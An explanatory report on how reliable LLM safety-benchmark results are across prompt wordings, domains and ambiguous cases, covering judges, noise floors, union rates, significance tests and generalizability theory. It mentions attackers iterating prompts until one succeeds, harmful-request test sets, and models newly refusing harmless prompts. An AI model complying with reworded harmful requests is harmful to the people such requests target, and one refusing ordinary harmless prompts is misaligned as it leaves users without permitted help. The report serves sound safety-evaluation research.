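# Do AI Safety Test Results Hold Across Wordings, Domains and Ambiguous Cases?

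## What is a vulnerability profile, and what could make it misleading?

A safety evaluation tests how a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, responds when a request or situation gives it a chance to do harm. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and outside researchers run them afterwards. The result is usually a percentage that summarizes the model's responses to one particular list of prompts, but people read it as a fact about the model, much as they read a crash rating as a fact about a car.

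### How a test produces a number

The smallest unit of a safety test is the test case, which consists of one situation and some idea of what a safe response would be. Testers put the case into words as a prompt, the text the model receives, and record the model's response. A judge then labels the response safe or unsafe. The judge can be a person, but it is usually another language model or a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories), because large tests produce more responses than people can read. The unsafe rate is the share of responses labelled unsafe. If the judge labels 40 of 400 responses unsafe, the unsafe rate is 10%.

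AILuminate, a public benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, works this way. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a written standard that defines 12 hazards and what counts as a violation, a stock of prompts, and a group of specially trained models that judge the responses. People rate a small percentage of the responses as a check. The benchmark converts the rate of violating responses into a grade from Poor to Excellent. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a system graded "Good" gave 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference system.

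The numbers in a vulnerability profile depend on choices made at every stage of testing, including which cases to use and how to instruct the judge. The main benchmark in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, consists of conversations that earlier models handled badly, and the company warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. When *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) varied only the judge's instructions, the harmful-response rate of one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

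Wording can also make a profile misleading. Most benchmarks test every model with a single published version of each test case, the canonical prompt. This keeps comparisons fair in the sense that all models face the same text. But Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* that it also relies on the assumption that one phrasing can represent the intent in general.

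### Equal scores, opposite profiles

A vulnerability profile lists a model's unsafe rate in each domain (or under each type of pressure on the model) instead of giving one overall score. A domain is a subject area or kind of situation, such as cybersecurity or medical advice, and testers draw their cases from several. The figures below are invented.

| Domain (100 test cases each) | Model A | Model B |
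|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 2% | 20% |
| Medical advice | 4% | 14% |
| Financial trading | 14% | 4% |
| Harassment | 20% | 2% |
| **Overall unsafe rate** | **10%** | **10%** |

The bottom row gives a buyer no reason to prefer one model over the other, but a hospital would have reason to choose one and a brokerage the other.

The bottom row is also less reliable than it looks, because it depends on how many cases the testers happened to write for each domain. If they had written 200 cybersecurity cases and left the other domains alone, model A's overall rate would fall to 8.4% and model B's would rise to 12%. Model A would then look like the safer model, even though both models' rates within each domain were the same as before.

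Real results can mislead in the same way, though less severely. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Tested without standing instructions, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Most of that gap came from a single domain, illegal substances. Someone who saw only the two overall figures might conclude that the newer model was slightly worse in every domain.

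Uneven profiles seem to be the norm. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) scored its models in ten domains and found none that was top-tier in all of them. The models' safety scores averaged 73.2% and ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. *PropensityBench* (2025) likewise described safety weaknesses as "highly domain-dependent". In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, the ranking of the models changed from one risk category to the next. An unsafe rate can also be misleading because it counts a vague lapse and a usable set of instructions equally. In the same benchmark, illegal activities had the lowest average unsafe rate of the seven categories (18.27%) but the highest rate of violations graded as highly actionable (13.28%).

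The rates in a profile are less certain than an overall rate because each is measured on only part of the sample. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size of a safety test set at 100 to 500 harmful prompts. In its example, 75 of 150 prompts produce unsafe results, so the measured rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 58%. If those 150 prompts were spread evenly over ten domains, each domain would have 15, and one more unsafe response would raise a domain's rate by almost seven points. Even with the 100 cases per domain in the invented table, a measured 2% is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%. That uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between 2% and 20%, but it could explain the gap between model A's 2% and 4%.

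### What a reader might infer from the table

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions and picks model A because it had a 4% failure rate in medical advice. The testers observed A's responses to 100 medical prompts, but the hospital is assuming the result will also hold for its patients' questions.

Using a vulnerability profile means assuming that the model will respond to other wordings as it did to the tested one. For example, a test case might ask in a complete sentence whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. A patient might type the same question on a phone, in lower case and with half the words missing. A pharmacist would give both the same answer, but we don't know whether model A would, because the testers only sent it the complete sentence. MLCommons acknowledges on its results page that testers choose from infinitely many possible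 prompts and that results vary with the choice.

A year later the hospital lets the same chatbot answer questions about unpaid bills and debt. No row of the table covers debt, so the hospital is extrapolating from the domains that were tested. The nearest is perhaps financial trading, where model A did rather badly, but it isn't clear that the two have much in common. The hospital is hoping that a low rate in medical advice reflects general carefulness in the model. The table gives a reason to doubt this, because whatever made model A careful about medicine did not carry over to harassment, where its rate was 20%. The hospital can't blame hard test cases for that rate, since model B scored 2% on the same cases.

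The remaining inference is from clear cases to ambiguous ones. In a clear case, informed people agree on the safe choice. If a man asks for help reading his partner's private messages without her knowledge, nearly everyone would want the model to decline. In an ambiguous case, informed people disagree about the safe choice or lack the facts to decide. For example, a mother might ask how to read her fourteen-year-old son's messages because she suspects that an adult stranger has been writing to him. Sensible people disagree about whether the model should help, and it can't check her story. Beyer and colleagues give an example of each kind from existing test sets. A question about how to stab a balloon so that it pops is plainly harmless, while a request for an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly to learn the warning signs, is ambiguous.

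Test makers prefer clear cases, with good reason, since a judge can be right or wrong only where there is a correct label. MLCommons describes its prompts as "clear cut, easy to interpret, and easy to assess". Beyer and colleagues recommend that tests of resistance to misuse include only content that most developers would consider harmful. The resulting unsafe rate therefore covers only situations where hardly anyone doubted the answer. Two models with identical rates on clear cases could still respond differently to the worried mother. Some developers therefore test ambiguous situations separately. Anthropic has a set of prompts with ambiguous context, and OpenAI uses conversations in which no single message reveals what the user intends.

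Each of these inferences can fail independently, so each needs its own evidence. Testing fifty more wordings of the ibuprofen question would not show how a model handles the hospital's debt service. Extra wordings are easy to write, but new domains need new test cases, and there is no agreed list of all domains from which to draw a fair sample. Ambiguous cases have no answer key, so testers must first decide what counts as a failure.

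### Rewording, changes of substance, and attacks

A wording variant is a rewritten prompt meant to keep everything that bears on the right answer unchanged. The patient's lower-case version of the ibuprofen question qualifies, but a version that adds "I also have kidney disease" does not, because it changes the safe answer. A model whose response turns from safe to unsafe on a wording variant has reacted to something that should not matter. It is also a fault if the response stays the same when the patient mentions kidney disease, since the model has then missed something that should change its answer.

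In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a detail bears on the right answer. "I am a nurse" might, depending on the question. Zhou and colleagues compared each canonical prompt with a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and a version recast as an indirect or hypothetical question. They had their judge check whether each rewrite kept the original intent, because a surface change can alter what the test measures. The hypothetical version seems the most debatable of the four, because people who ask hypothetically sometimes want something different.

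A test can also change in substance while the user's request stays the same. Anthropic tested its models a second time with the system prompt of its consumer chat service, which gives the model standing instructions, including safety instructions, before the conversation starts. With this prompt, Fable 5.1's harmless-response rate was 99.53% and Opus 5's was 98.54%, which reversed the two models' order from the first test. A vulnerability profile therefore describes a model in a particular set-up. The reversal is not evidence that the models are sensitive to wording, because the system prompt gave them new guidance about what to do.

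Wording variants also differ from attacks. An attacker, who may be a person or a program, tries prompt after prompt on a model and keeps what works. A tester who studies ordinary rewording fixes the variants in advance and sends the same ones to every model, whatever comes back. The resulting rates answer different questions: how often a determined adversary gets through with a given number of tries, and how much a result owes to an arbitrary choice of phrasing. MLCommons keeps the two apart by running a separate jailbreak benchmark, which measures how far a system's safety drops from its ordinary level when it is under attack. (The category figures from *Who Judges the Judges?* come from adversarial queries, so they describe resistance to attack.)

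The separation between testing and attacking isn't perfect. A tester who writes hundreds of variants and reports only the worst result has in effect carried out a crude attack. Testers can avoid this by fixing a small set of variants beforehand and reporting every result.

### Where the concern came from

The worry about wording began with tests of capability, where the score is the share of correct answers. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of a task, such as its capital letters, colons, spacing and numbering style. They used only formats that a "non-adversarial user" might choose. For each of 53 tasks, they sampled ten formats and calculated the spread, meaning the best accuracy minus the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. In the most extreme case, the accuracy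 of the open model LLaMA-2-13B differed by 76 points between equivalent formats. A format that suited one model often did not suit another. When one of two LLaMA-2 models led by at least two points under one format, there was about a 14% chance that it trailed by at least two under another.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) collected paraphrases of the instructions for 39 tasks, most of them machine-written and then checked by a person, and ran 20 models on them, for a total of about 6.5 million instances. On one task, a model ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Changing the word "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the performance of one version of the model Flan-T5 by 28% on average and raised that of a larger version by 46%. They concluded that a test should use many prompts, and that the way to combine the results depends on the purpose of the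 evaluation. A developer choosing a model for one product may care about its best prompt, while someone studying robustness wants to know how much performance varies.

Rankings were fairly stable in a later study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), which paraphrased the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks for 34 models. Scores still fell significantly. The rankings may have held partly because the models ranged from 87% accuracy down to about what guessing would give, and models that far apart are unlikely to change places. This study also reworded the questions, whereas Mizrahi and colleagues had reworded the instructions.

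Researchers applied this work to safety tests mostly in 2025 and 2026, and they had to change some of it. A quiz question has a known right answer, so averaging over paraphrases gives a sensible estimate of how often a model gets it right. For harmful requests, Zhou and colleagues argue that the union rate is more useful, because a single wording that works is enough for harm. The union rate is the share of test cases on which the model is unsafe under at least one wording. Adding wordings can never lower this rate, and would raise it by chance alone if the model's responses varied from run to run. Testers therefore also need to know the noise floor, which is how much the result changes when the identical prompt is run and scored again.

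## How is a sensitivity analysis of a safety evaluation designed?

A sensitivity analysis repeats a test while changing something that should not matter, in this case the wording of the prompts, and measures how much the result changes. Results can also change for other reasons. The model may respond differently each time, the judge may label the same response differently, or a rewrite may accidentally change the question. Most of the design consists of ways to distinguish these effects from the effect of wording.

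### What stays fixed and what varies

The tester starts by listing what every variant must share. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires variants to keep the same task, benchmark content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. The set-up around the prompt must also stay the same, including the model version, system prompt, response length limit and temperature (a setting for how randomly the model chooses words).

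A mistake in one version of the instructions can make wording look like the largest source of uncertainty. Messing tried five versions of the instructions for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and one version did not tell the model to answer with a letter. Many responses to that version were cut off at the length limit. Messing excluded it, and wording then accounted for 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average score. The share would have been 70% if Messing had kept that version and marked the truncated answers wrong.

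Even the model can change by accident. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks and had to discard 2,000 responses that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the planned Gemini 3 Pro. The mistake would have gone unnoticed without a record of which model produced each response.

Next, the tester chooses what to vary. For the patient's question about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets, a tester could change the format (lower case, no punctuation), a name (the tablets belong to Uncle David or Uncle Mohammed), the sentence wording, the tone, the framing (the patient asks hypothetically) or the language. These are listed roughly in order, from changes that clearly don't affect the right answer to changes that might. For instance, a frantic tone could suggest that the patient has already swallowed the tablets, which would call for a different answer.

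Variants that change one thing at a time are the easiest to interpret. Real messages tend to combine several changes, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and six dimensions with two settings each already give 64. A practical compromise is to test each dimension separately and add a few combined variants that resemble real messages.

The tester should also decide what the variants represent. Messing's statistical model treats them as a random sample from all the wordings someone might have used, which would allow conclusions about wordings nobody tested. Zhou and colleagues did not draw their five forms from any defined population, so they make no such claim. It seems safer to interpret most existing studies the same way. A tester who wanted to draw conclusions about untested wordings could sample variants from logs of real users' messages, if these are available.

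### Writing the variants and checking their meaning

Testers should write the variants before they see any results. Harmful requests are hard to rephrase with a safety-trained model, which will often refuse or water them down. Zhou and colleagues therefore relied mostly on translation software, which doesn't refuse. To make a paraphrase, they translated a request into a distant language such as Finnish or Korean and back into English. They accepted the result if an automatic comparison found it neither nearly identical to the original nor too far from it. For the mixed-language version, a program translated only the noun phrases into Chinese. Only the hypothetical version needed a language model. The drawback is that the other three rewrites depend on the same translation tools, so they probably resemble one another more than rewrites by different people would.

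Every model should then receive exactly the same text. Some earlier studies instead asked the tested model to translate or rephrase a request and then respond to it. Their results depend partly on how well the model rewrites, so a model that translates badly could look safe.

Zhou and colleagues used a judge model to check whether the rewrites kept the intent of the original prompts. It rated the intent as preserved in 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language prompts, but in only 82% of the hypothetical ones. A low unsafe rate on hypothetical prompts may therefore partly mean that the requests had become harmless. The same judge also decided which responses were unsafe, so its errors could affect both figures. A second judge model or human reviewers would make the check more convincing. It also helps to calculate the results with and without the doubtful rewrites.

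### The noise floor and the benign control

To measure how much results vary when the prompt stays the same, Zhou and colleagues sent the canonical prompt for each of 370 harmful requests five times at temperature zero, where a model is supposed to pick its most likely words. The wording of the responses still varied (98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeats differed), but none changed from safe to unsafe. With 370 requests, the true rate of such changes could still be up to 1%.

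Each model needs its own floor, measured under the settings that the main test uses, because the floor may not be zero for other models or settings. Zhou and colleagues measured it for only two of their five models, and chatbots often run at higher temperatures. Messing cites an experiment on capability tests in which the computing infrastructure caused accuracy to vary even at temperature zero, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

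Part of the noise can come from the judge. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) isolates this part by giving a judge duplicates of the same item and comparing the scores. Rescoring saved responses also measures only the judge's inconsistency, while rerunning the whole test combines it with variation in the model's responses. Neither procedure shows whether the scores are correct, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

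Caching can also make judges appear to have no noise. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) asked judges to score each response three times, and 99.8% of the repeats initially came back identical to the last character. The service that passed requests to the models had stored the first answer and was returning copies of it. Anand noticed only because each answer carried an identifier.

The other control is a set of benign prompts. If a mixed-language version of the harmful requests lowers a model's unsafe rate, the model may have recognized the danger better, or it may refuse more of anything in that style. Zhou and colleagues applied the same rewriting to 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a set that tests for needless refusals, and found new refusals about as often as they had found new unsafe responses. One would expect this if rewording made the models less predictable in general.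 Their harmless prompts covered different topics from the harmful ones, so pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject would make the comparison cleaner.

### Mean, spread, worst variant and union rate

Suppose testers send a model 300 harmful requests in the canonical wording and in four variants, and the unsafe rates are 10%, 9%, 13%, 8% and 10% (invented figures). Testers can summarize these rates in several ways.

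| Measure | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10% | How often does the model fail if users' wordings resemble this set? |
| Spread | 5 points | How much could the choice of a single wording have changed the published rate? |
| Worst variant | 13% | What would the rate be if everyone used the least favourable wording? |
| Union rate | 13% to 50% | What share of the requests gets an unsafe response in at least one wording? |

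The five rates only narrow the union rate to a range. If every request that fails in some wording also fails in the third one, the union rate is 13%. If no request fails in more than one wording, it is the sum of the five rates, 50%. Independent failures would give about 41%. To find the actual figure, testers have to check the individual requests. They can then learn something that the other measures can't show: a union rate near 13% would mean that the model has a fixed set of weak spots that almost any wording exposes, while a rate near 50% would mean that one wording finds only a small part of them.

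Zhou and colleagues report the gap between the union rate and the worst variant's rate, with a confidence interval above zero for all five models. This alone is weak evidence, since the union rate can never be lower than the worst variant's rate. Their noise floor is stronger evidence, because it shows that repeating one wording five times did not have the same effect as using five different wordings. At higher temperatures, the natural comparison would be with the union rate over an equal number of reruns of the canonical prompt.

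Naming one wording as the worst is also risky. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) examined the best prompts on capability tests, rather than the worst. Even with 200 examples, the prompt that most often ranked first typically did so in no more than 60% of the repeated evaluations. The worst variant's measured rate also tends to overstate its true rate, because the variant probably ranked worst partly by chance. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) offers a correction for the corresponding bias when developers pick the best prompt after looking at the scores. A simpler remedy is to identify the worst variant on half of the requests and measure its rate on the other half.

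### How much movement would chance produce?

Some spread would appear even if wording had no effect, so the spread of five points may not show that wording matters. If a model has a 10% chance of an unsafe response on each of 300 independent runs, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300), or 1.7 percentage points. The highest of five such rates will exceed the lowest by about 4 points on average. With 36 variants (six versions along each of six dimensions), the expected spread is about 7 points. Adding variants increases the spread even when none of them affects the model's responses, so comparing spreads between studies with different numbers of variants is misleading.

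The standard deviation of the rates is better for comparisons because it doesn't grow in this way. In the example, the variance of the five rates is 3.5 (in squared percentage points), and chance alone would produce about 3.0. That leaves 0.5 for wording, or a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. This estimate is very rough with only five variants, but it makes the effect of wording look smaller than "the unsafe rate ranged from 8% to 13%" does.

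These calculations treat the 1,500 responses as independent, but they usually aren't, because each wording uses the same 300 requests. If the model always responds to a given request the same way, rerunning a wording won't change its score. A five-point spread would then be a real difference between wordings on those 300 requests, though another 300 might show a different pattern. This is another reason to measure the noise floor rather than rely on the textbook formula alone.

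Because the requests are the same, testers can compare the outcomes for each request across wordings. McNemar's test does this using only the requests whose outcome changed. Suppose that between the canonical wording and the third variant, responses to 12 requests went from safe to unsafe and responses to 3 went from unsafe to safe. If wording had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. A test that treated the two sets of responses as unrelated would compare 30 failures under the canonical wording with 39 under the variant, and the corresponding probability would be about 25%.

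The third variant's p-value of 3.5% would normally count as significant, but the testers compared four variants with the canonical prompt and would have reported a difference for any of them. The more tests they run, the more likely it is that at least one will appear significant by chance. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 5% is 64%. To correct for this, Holm's method sets a stricter threshold for the smallest p-value (5% divided by the number of tests), then a slightly looser one for the next smallest, and so on until a test fails. With four tests, the first threshold is 1.25%, so the third variant does not pass.

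Zhou and colleagues ran 20 McNemar tests, of which 6 remained significant after the correction. They warn that the other 14 are weak evidence of no effect. A typical test had only 26 requests whose result changed. With that few, a test has a good chance of detecting an effect only if at least 78% of the changes are in the same direction.

To claim that wording makes no important difference, testers need an equivalence test. They choose the smallest difference that would matter and check whether the confidence interval for the measured difference lies entirely within that margin. Gringras chose a margin of two percentage points for a study of scaffolds, the software that wraps a model and organizes its work in several steps. One scaffold lowered the share of safe responses by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but too small to matter by this standard.

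Even then, an average can hide large differences between benchmarks. A second scaffold also changed the overall result by only 0.8 points, but it lowered scores by 7.6 points on a test of social bias and raised them by 4.1 on a test of truthfulness. Of 12 comparisons on individual benchmarks, only 4 met the two-point standard. Testers studying wording should likewise check equivalence in each domain before saying that rewording is harmless.

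### Fixing the analysis in advance

A sensitivity analysis involves so many reasonable choices that someone who makes them after seeing the data can reach almost any conclusion without cheating. Gringras lists 29 such choices for a single study. The usual safeguard is preregistration, where researchers deposit their hypotheses, exclusion rules and statistical tests with a public registry before they collect data. Gringras did this and logged every departure from the plan.

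One of the study's benchmarks was meant to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but its questions tested factual knowledge about AI models. Gringras added a proper sycophancy benchmark and kept the old questions as a control. Gringras also replaced the planned statistical model with a simpler one. Preregistration didn't prevent either problem, but the log lets readers see what changed and judge whether it matters.

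The plan should include a power calculation, which gives the smallest effect the study could reliably detect. With 500 cases per condition and a baseline of 90% safe responses, Gringras had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 5.8 percentage points. Detecting a two-point drop as reliably would require many more cases, or a more precise design that compares each case's results across conditions.

Confidence intervals also need to account for multiple wordings of the same request. A bootstrap that resamples individual responses counts five wordings of one request as five separate pieces of evidence. Gringras, and Zhou and colleagues, instead resampled whole cases, keeping all the responses to each case together.

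When several analysis choices are defensible, the researcher can repeat the analysis under every combination and report all the results, because a single analysis published alone could look conclusive. This method is called a specification curve. In Gringras's main set of 18 combinations, one scaffold lowered safety significantly every time. For the scaffold with opposite effects on bias and truthfulness, the main analysis showed a slight decline in safety, but 74% of a wider set of 384 combinations showed a significant improvement.

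### How many domains, wordings and runs?

Readers of a benchmark usually want to compare models, rather than wordings for one model, so they need to know how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between the models. Educational researchers had the same problem with exams, where a student's mark also depends on the questions and the examiner. Their solution, generalizability theory, splits the variation in scores by source.

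Imagine that testers run every model in every domain and in every wording. Each combination is a cell, and its score is the model's unsafe rate on a batch of cases. The theory treats that score as a sum:

score = overall average + model + domain + wording + (model × domain) + (model × wording) + (domain × wording) + residual

The "model" term is how safe a model is overall compared with the others. The "model × domain" term covers a model's strengths and weaknesses across domains, such as being safe on medicine but unsafe on harassment. The "model × wording" term covers wordings that affect some models more than others. The residual is everything else, including noise from run to run. The "domain", "wording" and "domain × wording" terms don't affect comparisons between models, because each shifts every model's score equally, as when a domain is hard for all of them.

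Each remaining term has a variance: Vm for models, Vmd for model × domain, Vmv for model × wording and Vres for the residual. If the test uses nd domains, nv wordings and nr runs per cell, the generalisability coefficient is

G = Vm / (Vm + Vmd/nd + Vmv/nv + Vres/(nd × nv × nr))

G is the share of variance in the observed scores that reflects stable differences between models. It ranges from 0, where the scores don't indicate which model is generally safer, to 1, where all the variance comes from those differences. Many researchers treat 0.8 as the minimum for a reliable measurement.

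For an invented example, let Vm be 40, Vmd 60, Vmv 15 and Vres 100, with one run per cell.

| Domains | Wordings | Runs per model | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.68 |

The third row is 40 / (40 + 60/5 + 15/1 + 100/5), or 40/87. It needs as many runs as the second row but produces a much better measurement, because in this example models differ more in how they respond to domains than to wordings. Using the five runs to repeat a single prompt would give a G of only 0.30. The true figure could be even lower, because repeats can't average out any part of the residual that comes from particular combinations of model, domain and wording.

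Adding wordings cannot make up for having too few domains. With one domain and an unlimited number of wordings, G approaches 40 / (40 + 60), or 0.40, which is lower than the G for five domains with one wording each. But using every run to add another domain would also be wasteful. Eight domains with three wordings each take 24 runs and give a G of 0.71, slightly higher than five domains with five wordings each, which take 25 runs. The best plan also depends on effort, because domains take more work to add than wordings.

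Anand found the same kind of ceiling in real data, with judges instead of domains. The study covered general chat benchmarks, not safety tests, and judges scored responses from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of chat questions, G could not rise above 0.60 with a single judge, however many questions that judge scored, because some judges consistently favoured some models. When Anand included only six current judge models, the ceiling rose to 0.80, just short of the usual standard. G therefore depends on which judges, domains and wordings researchers consider acceptable, and they should report which ones they accept.

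To estimate the variances, Messing recommends a small pilot study that varies each factor a little, followed by a projection of how the error would shrink under different designs. Messing (whose salary for this work came from MLCommons) tried this on 141 prompts and responses from AILuminate. Differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average score, and the wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Because the responses were already fixed, the study did not measure how models react to reworded requests.

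The projections are still a useful guide to spending. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge and one version. A design with five versions and eight repeats of everything cost 120 times as much and reduced the error by only another 5%.

Collecting more data without accounting for these sources of error can make confidence intervals less reliable. Messing simulated this with public comparisons of chatbots, using one judge and one version of the instructions. At 2,000 comparisons, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time, because they kept narrowing around the average for that one set-up.

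G is hard to estimate when there are few models, because Vm is then estimated from very little data. Gringras, with six models and four benchmarks, obtained a G of 0.25 with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, which covers most of the possible range. Anand therefore prefers to report the smallest difference between two models that a test can detect, which can be calculated without Vm. If the invented variances above are in squared percentage points, the design with five domains and five wordings can distinguish two models only if their unsafe rates differ by about 12 points or more.

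G can also be low when the measurements are good. The formula counts model × domain differences as error because they make it harder to produce a single overall ranking. For a hospital choosing a chatbot, those differences are the useful part of the result. When Vmd is large, it may be sensible to publish the vulnerability profile and drop the overall score.

### Getting more from fewer runs

Testing every model in every domain with every wording, several times each, soon takes a large number of runs, and each combination may have few cases. One approach is to use data from all the domains when estimating the rate of unsafe responses in each. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute that does this by assuming that the domains' rates come from a common distribution. If a model gives 3 unsafe responses to 15 prompts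 in one domain, and its rate elsewhere is about 5%, the estimate for that domain will fall between 5% and 20%. This is called partial pooling. The more data a domain has, the less the others influence its estimate.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, because there were more reasoning questions. The statistical model instead weights the two domains equally and estimates overall performance as halfway between them, with a wide interval that reflects how much they differ.

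In a safety profile, partial pooling can make a real weakness in a domain with few cases look milder than it is. How much milder depends on the prior, the assumption about plausible values that the analyst states before seeing the data. The prior in the Claude example assumes that domains differ very little. In a test with an unsafe rate around 10%, the same prior would imply typical differences of only a percentage point or so. The thousands of answers in the example easily outweighed this assumption, but 15 answers per domain would not. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before using it, and a safety tester should also repeat the analysis with a looser prior.

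Their rule for declaring two models equivalent also seems doubtful. They count performance as the same if the narrower of the two models' intervals lies completely inside the wider one. But a model tested on very few cases has a wide interval that could contain almost any other model's. Gringras's approach, which fixes a margin in advance, doesn't have this problem.

The software was in beta when the paper appeared in May 2025. According to its documentation, HiBayES now reads logs from Inspect, the institute's program for running evaluations, and tracks data, code and results so that others can repeat an analysis. Users can add their own statistical models. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a conference paper whose models are part of the package, compared it with simpler methods. On a test of AI agents, its estimates of how much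 extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. The same paper describes such methods as "largely absent" from AI evaluation.

Evaluators who would rather not choose priors can use evalstats, a toolkit for small samples introduced in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). It relies mainly on conventional confidence intervals and tests, and includes corrections for the LLM judge's errors.

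Another way to save money is to run only a small share of the combinations of question and prompt template and estimate the rest. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called PromptEval. It spreads the runs about evenly across templates and across questions. It then estimates how favourable each template is and how hard each question is, and predicts the missing results from the difference between the two numbers. On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates, using only as many runs as it takes to test two templates in full. Testers can use this distribution to find the median score, or the score that a user with an unlucky phrasing would get.

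*N$^2$* (2025) extends this idea by using similar results across 15 models and 57 tasks to estimate the missing ones, whereas PromptEval treats each model and task separately.

PromptEval's results come from capability tests, and there are two reasons to be careful with it in safety work. The first is that unsafe responses can be rare. In a grid of 100 requests and 100 wordings, a 5% sample contains 500 runs, and at an unsafe rate of 2% only about 10 of them would be failures. The second, more basic reason is that PromptEval assumes a template is equally helpful or unhelpful for every question. That may be good enough for estimating each wording's overall rate, but the union rate depends on whether different requests fail in different wordings, and Zhou and colleagues found that they do. PromptEval can't measure these differences because it assumes they don't exist, so testers still have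 to run the full grid to get the union rate.

Adaptive methods decide during the test what to run next. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey, distinguishes methods that select the most informative next item from methods that decide when to stop. Many of the item-selection methods need a bank of items whose difficulty is already known, which new safety tests rarely have. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a stopping rule that works without such a bank. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) directs runs to the prompts whose results are still uncertain. On a set of harmful requests, it needed an average of four runs per prompt before it had tried every prompt at least once. Until then, its estimates for the untried prompts came from the prior alone. These methods suit a tester who wants to estimate one rate with as few runs as possible, but they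 suit a sensitivity analysis less well because different models may be tested on different prompts.

### What others need in order to repeat the analysis

Published evaluations often don't report repeat runs or statistical uncertainty. Anand's audit of 628 papers found that fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

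To repeat a sensitivity analysis, other researchers need the exact version of each model and the dates of the runs, since providers update and withdraw models. They also need the system prompt, temperature and length limit. For the judge, they need the same details, plus its instructions and how well it agrees with human labels. The report should explain how the testers produced the variants, when they finalized them, and how many failed the meaning check. It should give the number of cases, wordings and runs in each cell and the noise floor for each model. It should also list every exclusion and every departure from the plan. For example, Gringras's 2,696 excluded records include 625 empty responses, most of which had hit the length limit. A reader who counts empty responses as refusals would want to include them.

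The most useful thing to publish is the label for every response, with its case, wording and run. With these labels, readers can calculate a union rate, a paired test or G, which they can't do from a table of averages. They can also try a different analysis if they disagree with the original. Zhou and colleagues released their labels and prompts, which they could do because the harmful requests were already public. If the requests are not public, testers can still release the labels, describe the rewriting rules, and share the prompts only with vetted researchers.

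## How far do results move when only the wording of the test changes?

When testers reword the prompts, the unsafe rate averaged over hundreds of requests usually changes by a few percentage points. The result for a single scenario can change much more, in one published case from about 0% to nearly 90%. The same model can show both results because some requests become unsafe in a new wording while others become safe, and the average reflects only the net change.

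### Steady averages, unsteady requests

The clearest evidence on harmful requests comes from Zhou and colleagues. They took 370 requests involving physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent crime from two public collections. They sent each one to five models as a canonical prompt and in four rewritten forms (paraphrased, translated into Chinese, mixed-language and hypothetical). The judge labelled a response unsafe only if it contained something that would help a person carry out the request. A human annotator separately labelled 185 of the responses and mostly agreed with the judge in both Chinese and English.

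Averaged over the five models, the unsafe rate stayed between 8% and 13% whatever the form. The individual models moved more.

| Model | Canonical prompt | Lowest and highest form | Union rate | Harmless prompts newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 4.3% to 7.0% | 12.4% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 7.3% to 13.5% | 16.8% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 6.5% to 14.9% | 27.8% | 10% |
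| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 10.8% to 15.1% | 20.5% | 14% |
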